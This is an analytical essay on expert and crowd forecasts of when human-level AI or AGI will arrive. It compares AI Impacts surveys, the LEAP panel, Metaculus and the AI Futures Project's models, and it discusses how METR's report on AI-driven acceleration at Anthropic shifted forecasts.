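The first two rounds went to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones to authors from six venues.

| Survey | Venues | Responses (response rate) | HLMI: median | Full automation of labour: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
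| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

The medians up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) confirms that almost all the questions were identical to those in the 2016 survey.

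HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers estimating its date are asked to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They are also asked to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts once somebody could build it, even if no employer adopts it.

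The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. The four venues added in 2023 don't explain the shift, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that year's sample held very similar opinions to everyone else. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but two surveys can't show whether researchers changed their minds before or after using them.

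Their expectations for specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the date by which researchers gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved only one year earlier, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Most of the 32 tasks were expected in less than ten years, so their dates couldn't move much earlier. Even so, the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. Researchers may have decided that fewer obstacles remained between the tasks and HLMI, or their HLMI answers may have followed the general mood about AI.

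The further move from 2047 to 2042 is also a real change in the answers. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2027, so very little of its probability fell in the 14 months before the next survey. Those months passing without HLMI would, on their own, have moved the median about a year later, but the median moved five years earlier.

It is less certain that the whole field changed its mind, because nine in ten people invited in 2024 didn't respond. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that unusual people were more likely to take part in the 2023 survey and found none that would affect the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the survey, but most answers came from people who had given the question little thought.

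The 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. These researchers may expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs.

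A rough calculation suggests that this bias is modest. If company researchers should make up an extra tenth of the sample, and all of them would give a 90% chance of HLMI by the survey's median year, the combined chance for that year would rise from 50% to 54%. In the 2023 survey, the chance rose by an average of two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so four extra points would bring the date forward by about two years.

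### From three answers to a curve

Each researcher gives three points on a probability curve, and AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them. This is a smooth, lopsided curve with two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches into the future. AI Impacts then averages the curves, giving each researcher equal weight, and the median date is when the averaged curve reaches 50%. In 2023, the average combined 1,714 sets of answers about HLMI.

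As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out, both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The choice of curve matters most for people who expect a long wait. Take an invented researcher, Jonas, who gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 23% within 50. These answers fit a constant chance of about 0.5% a year almost perfectly, which is one of the shapes a gamma distribution can take. If h is that yearly rate, the fitted median is

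ln(2) / h ≈ 0.693 / 0.00513 ≈ 135 years

Jonas said nothing about any date more than 50 years away, so the 135 years come entirely from the curve. He may think HLMI will probably never arrive. A gamma distribution can't represent that view, because its total probability eventually reaches 100%.

Averaging respondents' probability curves can also give a different date from the middle respondent's median. Suppose Keiko, Lars and Mina have medians 8, 30 and 40 years away, and each assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival. Their chances of arrival within 20 years are 82%, 37% and 29%, which average just under 50%. The combined median is therefore about 20 years away rather than 30, because Keiko's high probability pulls up the average. If the medians were 8, 10 and 30 years, the combined median would be later than the middle one, at about 13 years rather than 10.

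AI Impacts, like Metaculus, reports the median of an average curve, whereas LEAP reports the median expert's answer. The two surveys' published dates could therefore differ by several years even if their experts held the same views.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts uses two versions of every question about timing and randomly assigns each researcher to one of them. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, researchers name the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the "fixed-years" version, they give the chance that it will happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

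Answers to both versions are points on the same probability curve, so the two versions should give the same date. In 2023, the median wait for HLMI was 17 years (2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years (2057) with fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

One possible reason is that asking for the year with a 90% chance implies that the event will almost certainly happen. A doubter can't easily answer "never" to that question, but can enter 5%, 10% and 20% when given years and asked for percentages. People may also choose cautiously low percentages for any event that sounds extraordinary, whichever years they are given. Neither explanation shows which version is closer to what researchers believe, and many may have had no definite belief before they saw the question.

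The 17-year difference between the two versions of the question is larger than the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023, and more than three times the latest change of five years. Every survey used both versions, so the effect of the wording should largely cancel out when one year is compared with another. Grace and colleagues note that even the version that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined 37 years in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift towards earlier dates than of any particular date.

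The effect also matters for comparisons with Metaculus, where forecasters start by choosing a most likely date. Metaculus's method is closer to the fixed-probabilities version, which gives earlier dates. If AI Impacts had used only that version in 2023, its result would have been about seven years closer to the Metaculus crowd's.

### All tasks and all occupations

The other change in wording has a far larger effect. AI Impacts asks some of its participants about the "full automation of labour", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, it asks them to consider what is feasible and ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

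An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could still be out of reach. The chance of full automation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI:

P(full automation by year y) ≥ P(HLMI by year y)

The answers break this rule by a wide margin. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but didn't give full automation a 50% chance until 2116. The gap between the two medians was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts gave many questions only to random subsets of its participants, so differences between the people answering are unlikely to explain the gap.

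*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says full automation gets a later date because it requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. But the AI Impacts question explicitly excludes adoption. If specialists can misread the question this way, busy researchers answering the survey may have done so too, which would explain part of the gap.

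The order of the questions may also contribute to the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a diplomat or a childminder will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Participants who saw the HLMI question didn't answer these preliminary questions, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention both differences but say they don't know what causes the gap.

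Another calculation in the same survey supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median field would reach that level in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is only a partial check, because each researcher considered a single field of AI, and work such as nursing or plumbing depends on many.

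Other answers suggest that researchers don't think through what "every task" includes. Todd reports that in the 2024 survey the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, 12 years later than the date for doing every task better than people. Many people would expect a machine that surpasses every mathematician, and costs less, to solve at least one of these problems quickly, though the two dates can be consistent because human mathematicians haven't solved most of them either.

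Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers to almost the same question. The full-automation date of 2098 shows that researchers' acceptance of an early date for human-level AI depends heavily on how concretely they have to imagine it. The later date isn't more trustworthy, though, especially as part of it may come from fitted curves like Jonas's, which extend well beyond the years researchers considered.

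### The LEAP panel's definition and dates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a more precise definition. To count as AGI, an AI system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job;
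- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year they would expect this to happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

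The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A system that surpassed the best programmers, accountants and translators but only matched an average architect wouldn't qualify. As with the four tests for weakly general AI, the date depends on the last requirement to be met, but here there are hundreds of occupations instead of four tests. The dates also depend on the panel's future opinion, and a system may qualify a year or two before half of a large group of experts agree that it does.

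LEAP has no earlier date for AGI to compare with 2050. The survey repeated only one question from an earlier wave, about how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

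The shift is mild, since about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and among the rest, only slightly more moved up than down. It suggests that an AGI question in 2025 would have produced somewhat later dates, but the scale measures AI's effect on society, so we can't infer from it how many years later.

### What conditioning on arrival does

The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Because it excludes the possibility that AGI comes later or never, it is earlier than the date by which the experts think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived.

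Let p be the chance of arrival before 2100. For any year t before then, the full chance of arrival by t is

P(T ≤ t) = p × P(T ≤ t | T < 2100)

With p at 80%, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For the full chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

The experts' date without the condition is about 2057, halfway between the conditional median of 2050 and the conditional upper quartile of 2065. That is roughly seven years later than the published date. The lower quartile moves less, from 2039 to about 2042.

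This is an approximation, because it multiplies the panel's median answers to two separate questions, and the experts who gave late dates may also be the ones who doubt that AGI will arrive at all. The direction of the correction is certain, but its size is very sensitive to p. If the experts had given AGI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, the same conditional median of 2050 would have meant an unconditional median of 2100.

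The Metaculus dates need almost no such correction, because the crowd puts only one or two percent of its probability beyond the end of its range. AI Impacts' dates are conditional on science not being disrupted, and the gamma curves are conditional on HLMI arriving eventually. Comparing 2030, 2042 and 2050 therefore mixes one unconditional date with two that leave out some of the futures in which AI is late.

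### The definitions side by side

| Demand | Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | First general AI (Metaculus) | HLMI (AI Impacts) | AGI (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work | A language test, school mathematics and an Atari game | Multiple-choice questions and short programming problems | Every task | 90% of useful tasks in every non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Roughly an educated adult | Roughly a panel of specialists on the multiple-choice test | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional |
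| Physical work | None | Assembling a model car | Every task | None |
| Passing for human | In a short conversation | For two hours with a hostile judge | Not required | Not required |
| Cost | No limit | No limit | Cheaper than a person | At most five times a person's |
| Availability | A demonstration or a credible claim is enough | A demonstration or a credible claim is enough | Feasible to build | Commercially available |
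| Who decides | Disputes go to the question's author and two experts | Disputes go to the question's author and two experts | Nobody | A majority of the panel |

The Metaculus questions differ from the others mainly in requiring a system to pass tests rather than do jobs. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be unable to do an office job. But the Metaculus definition of general AI is stricter than LEAP's in two ways, since LEAP's doesn't require the system to use a robot or pretend to be human.

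HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI on most lines of the table. It includes all physical work, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and must cost less than a person, while LEAP's AGI can cost up to five times as much. LEAP's definition is stricter mainly in requiring a commercial product and in naming the 90th percentile, where AI Impacts refers only to "human workers". AI Impacts' respondents nevertheless put HLMI at 2042, eight years before the LEAP experts' date for AGI, even though they answered 16 months earlier, when AI was much less capable. Something other than the definitions must explain this, such as the choice of experts, the method of pooling or the vagueness of "every task".

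### How much of the gap is disagreement about progress

In March 2026, a month before the LEAP survey, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was April 2028. The LEAP experts' date was 2050, about 22 years later.

Other Metaculus forecasts show how far one site's dates move when the milestone changes, which gives a rough idea of how much of this is due to the definitions.

| Step | Years added | Date reached |
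|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | – | April 2028 |
| Harder tests: first general AI on Metaculus, March 2026 | 4.4 | September 2032 |
| Wide economic effects: the Metaculus gap between general and transformative AI, November 2025 | 10.5 | Early 2043 |
| What remains to the LEAP experts' median | About 7 | 2050 |
| Removing the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 | About 7 | 2057 |

The 4.4-year gap is a fairly good measure of how much the definition moves the date, since similar crowds answered the two questions. The next 10.5 years are a much less certain measure, because few people forecast transformative AI and that milestone requires AI to change the economy, not just be capable of changing it. LEAP's AGI only has to be on sale, so the 10.5 years probably overstate the effect of LEAP's definition. However, AI could transform the economy before it surpasses top professionals in every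 occupation.

Differences in definition therefore explain between a fifth and two-thirds of the published 22-year gap, and about half seems a reasonable estimate. Without the condition on arrival, the gap grows to 29 years and definitions explain at most half of it. The rest comes from both disagreement about progress and differences in method, and it is probably too large for method alone to explain.

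A survey from October 2026 supports the idea that a looser definition brings experts close to the Metaculus dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about "AGI", defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer falls near the start of the three-to-five-year range, which suggests a date of about 2029. But the sample is small, and these researchers answered after a summer of rapid progress that the LEAP panel hadn't seen.

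Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress when they are all asked about the same event. LEAP panellists estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, a nine-year range that differences in definition can't explain.

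The experts expect AI to handle a full day's programming task by 2030 but not to reach AGI for another 20 years. So they either expect progress to take a long time to spread from well-defined software tasks to every office job, or doubt that success on such tasks is good evidence of ability in the rest of the work.

If AI speeds up its own development, the last and most difficult occupations could be automated soon after programming, and the extra requirements in LEAP's definition would add only a few years. If it doesn't, each occupation could take years of separate work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

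AI Impacts' respondents were also divided in 2023 over the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was an "even chance" that the argument was broadly correct.

The experts might answer this differently now. A METR report published on 5 November 2026 concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes much more urgent warnings from AI safety researchers in the weeks around the report, and says some former sceptics have partly changed their views. The LEAP experts gave their dates six months before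 the report, and AI Impacts' respondents almost two years before it.

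## Forecasts from small teams and explicit models

Within five days of METR's report on Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. In August, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had expected one around the end of 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had expected one around 2030.

### Measuring the length of a task

The team's first models started from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

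Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single set was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The easiest set has 66 small steps from software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. RE-Bench is much harder, with problions on which most experts make progress if they have eight hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results, with the success rate falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

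A model's time horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon to forecast the automated coder. This seems sensible, since few companies would replace their programmers with an AI that failed half the time.

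### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from its present length H₀ to a required length H is

d × log₂(H / H₀) months

Suppose that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is about 4,400 times the 27 minutes of Opus 4.5, which takes 12.1 doublings. At four months per doubling, the wait is 48.5 months, so counting from December 2025 gives December 2029. Other assumptions give these dates:

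| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | October 2028 | February 2029 | October 2029 |
| 1 working year | December 2029 | June 2030 | June 2031 |
| 3 working years | June 2030 | January 2031 | March 2032 |
| 100 working years | March 2032 | December 2032 | July 2034 |

Nobody knows which row is right. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, but at four months per doubling the horizon grows from one to the other in only 41 months. An error in the doubling time affects every doubling, so even a fairly small one can move the date by more than a year.

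### What the full model adds

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, adjusts this simple extrapolation for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's help with AI research, which would bring it forward. The team also prefers to assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

That last assumption can matter more than anything in the table. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

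5.5 + 5.5 × 0.9 + 5.5 × 0.9² + … = 5.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 55 months

The horizon passes the 100-year requirement and then becomes infinite, all in under five years. The team argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon will then have no limit. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't show when. With ordinary exponential growth and Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, his median for the automated coder was 2034, five years later than in his preferred version. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months gave a median of 2030.

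Once AI can do all the coding, the main limit in the model is "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder can set up experiments very quickly but may choose poor ones. A superhuman AI researcher also has the taste of the best human researcher. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

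How quickly AI gets from one milestone to the next depends largely on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of the speed of research can take less time than the last, even without more computing power. With the median settings of December 2025, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. But the settings are uncertain, and in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster.

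Some of these settings come from data and others are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. In December, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. He gave a 10% chance to dates before mid-2027 and another 10% to dates after 2085.

### The revisions up to August 2026

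The first model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That year was the team's most likely single year, not its median. Lifland, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026), complains that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with medians from the new model, and presented his settings as Kokotajlo's. The medians themselves moved like this:

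| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
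| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The later dates at the turn of 2026 came more from corrections to the model than from news about AI. With Lifland's settings, the new model's date for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder, was about five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from a smaller boost from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the productivity of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated the boost from early systems. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and updated estimates accounted for the rest.

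In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four and Lifland cut his to 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They did so because several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the fast trend that METR had seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple extrapolation, his two changes move the date from March 2032 to December 2029, and the shorter doubling time accounts for 21 of the 27 months. The other six come from his judgement about what a given horizon means, which METR's measurements can't settle.

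By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, AI's speed-up of programmers' work, which avoids this problem. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they extend is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

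which gives May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds only about three and a half months.

The present uplift is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure, based on a METR study. That study probably underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would give spring 2030. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in an April survey, which would give September 2027. The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Lifland still gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070.

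### The METR report on Anthropic

Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Zvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

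The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable choices give different estimates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known news site, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of its acceleration illusory, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

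METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and did little research entirely on its own.

In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

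Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that revealing the causes could help other developers go faster. This is a fair point, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic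 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

### From the report to 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A simple calculation comes close to this. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

A value of 1.9 gives 1.7 times the historical pace. At that pace, three years of progress would take 21 months, and less if AI's contribution kept growing. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6 times the historical pace.

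The most aggressive version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Such a surprise should reduce confidence in the model, but by how much depends on how easily METR could have been wrong. Take an invented reader, Nadia, who gives a 90% chance to Kokotajlo's model being right and 10% to a rival model in which AI research speeds up sooner. If METR's finding had a 4% chance under the first model and 40% under the rival, her confidence in the rival should rise to

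(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 53%

But if the finding had a 15% chance even under Kokotajlo's model, because METR might well have reported such a figure by mistake, the rival's probability rises to only 23%. With so much of the evidence redacted, Nadia has little basis for choosing between these calculations.

The AI Futures Project used several methods to get from the speed-up to a new date:

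| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All four methods depend on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The February date is probably the weakest, because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model and so depends on combinations of settings that the team had little reason in August to believe. The date moved later when the team also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

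The forecasters combined these results with their own judgement. They also put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

### Objections and replies

In 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym examined the first model's code and found that its results depended heavily on the shape of the curve. He drew two curves that rose faster than an exponential and fitted METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. He also criticised the team for starting every simulation at a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, even though METR's measurements were uncertain.

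Lifland checked the critique before publication, agreed with some of it and promised changes. That July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The switch to coding uplift better addresses the point about curves, because the team thinks the exact shape matters much less for uplift than for time horizons. The model still requires judgement, since uplift is difficult to measure.

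Zvi disagrees only mildly with the newest forecast. He puts the chance for 2027 not far under 50%, and he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He thinks many people should have expected faster progress months before the METR report, and that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot.

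The blogger Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, disagrees more strongly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI could be excellent at designing training methods and still lack the data to surpass the best lawyers or negotiators, so METR's findings shouldn't change the minds of people who expected progress to stall at that point. This is a good objection to the forecast for TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

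Tadepalli's other argument, which affects both, is that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration, even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. If so, AI may account for less than 80% of the acceleration. At 40%, the earlier calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this. Having enough would help progress continue, but it wouldn't show what caused the acceleration so far.

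In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions whether benchmarks are a good guide to real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than in METR's tests. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would suggest.

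Naam's data doesn't directly contradict the METR report, which is about Anthropic. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed data. Anthropic may be moving faster than OpenAI. But METR's estimate comes from well-specified tasks, and a superhuman AI researcher would also have to handle vague and badly organised ones. Naam's data is therefore a good reason to forecast a later date than simply extrapolating the benchmarks would give.

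### Whether other forecasters moved too

Kokotajlo began forecasting early dates for AGI years before Lifland did. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November and 2027 in late 2022. Lifland's was still about 2050 in July 2022 and reached 2032 only in December 2024. Both medians moved about three or four years later during 2025.

Many others, including the Metaculus crowd, did the same. Wiblin (2026) recalls that in the second half of the year, forecast timelines became longer than they had been before OpenAI's first reasoning models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes another shift in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

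The swing was therefore fairly widespread, but these forecasters were not working independently. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing, and that August he announced a later median after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Agreement among people who share arguments and read the same METR charts is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent forecasters.

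Comparisons with other teams also depend on the milestone. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) adapted a Metaculus question to define AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts. An AI could automate AI research without meeting this definition if nobody had trained it to pass for human.

Around the time of the METR report, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, warned of a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI would cause a disaster with very many deaths or the overthrow of the government. According to Mother Jones, this view is an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think they are more likely to be a few years away.

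## How far the forecasts and their shifts can be trusted

Neither of the two Metaculus questions has resolved, so nobody can score a forecast of general AI yet. The closest thing to a result is a forecast from spring 2023, when the crowd gave weakly general AI an even chance of arriving by January 2026. The question was still open in October 2026. This counts only slightly against the crowd, since events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. It may not count at all, because the question could still resolve to a date in the past.

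Older predictions have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The dates varied widely, and the experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because people learn good judgement from quick feedback, which predictions made decades ahead don't provide.

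The Metaculus crowd's median forecast of the wait for weakly general AI shrank from about 26 years in October 2021 to ten months in October 2026, so the crowd doesn't keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. But its members still get no feedback on this question, so the best available evidence of their reliability is how they and other forecasters have done on narrower questions about AI.

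### Accuracy on earlier AI questions

Metaculus studied its own record on 64 yes/no questions about AI and 88 questions about a number or a date. It scored both the community prediction and the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Number and date questions (CRPS) |
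|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

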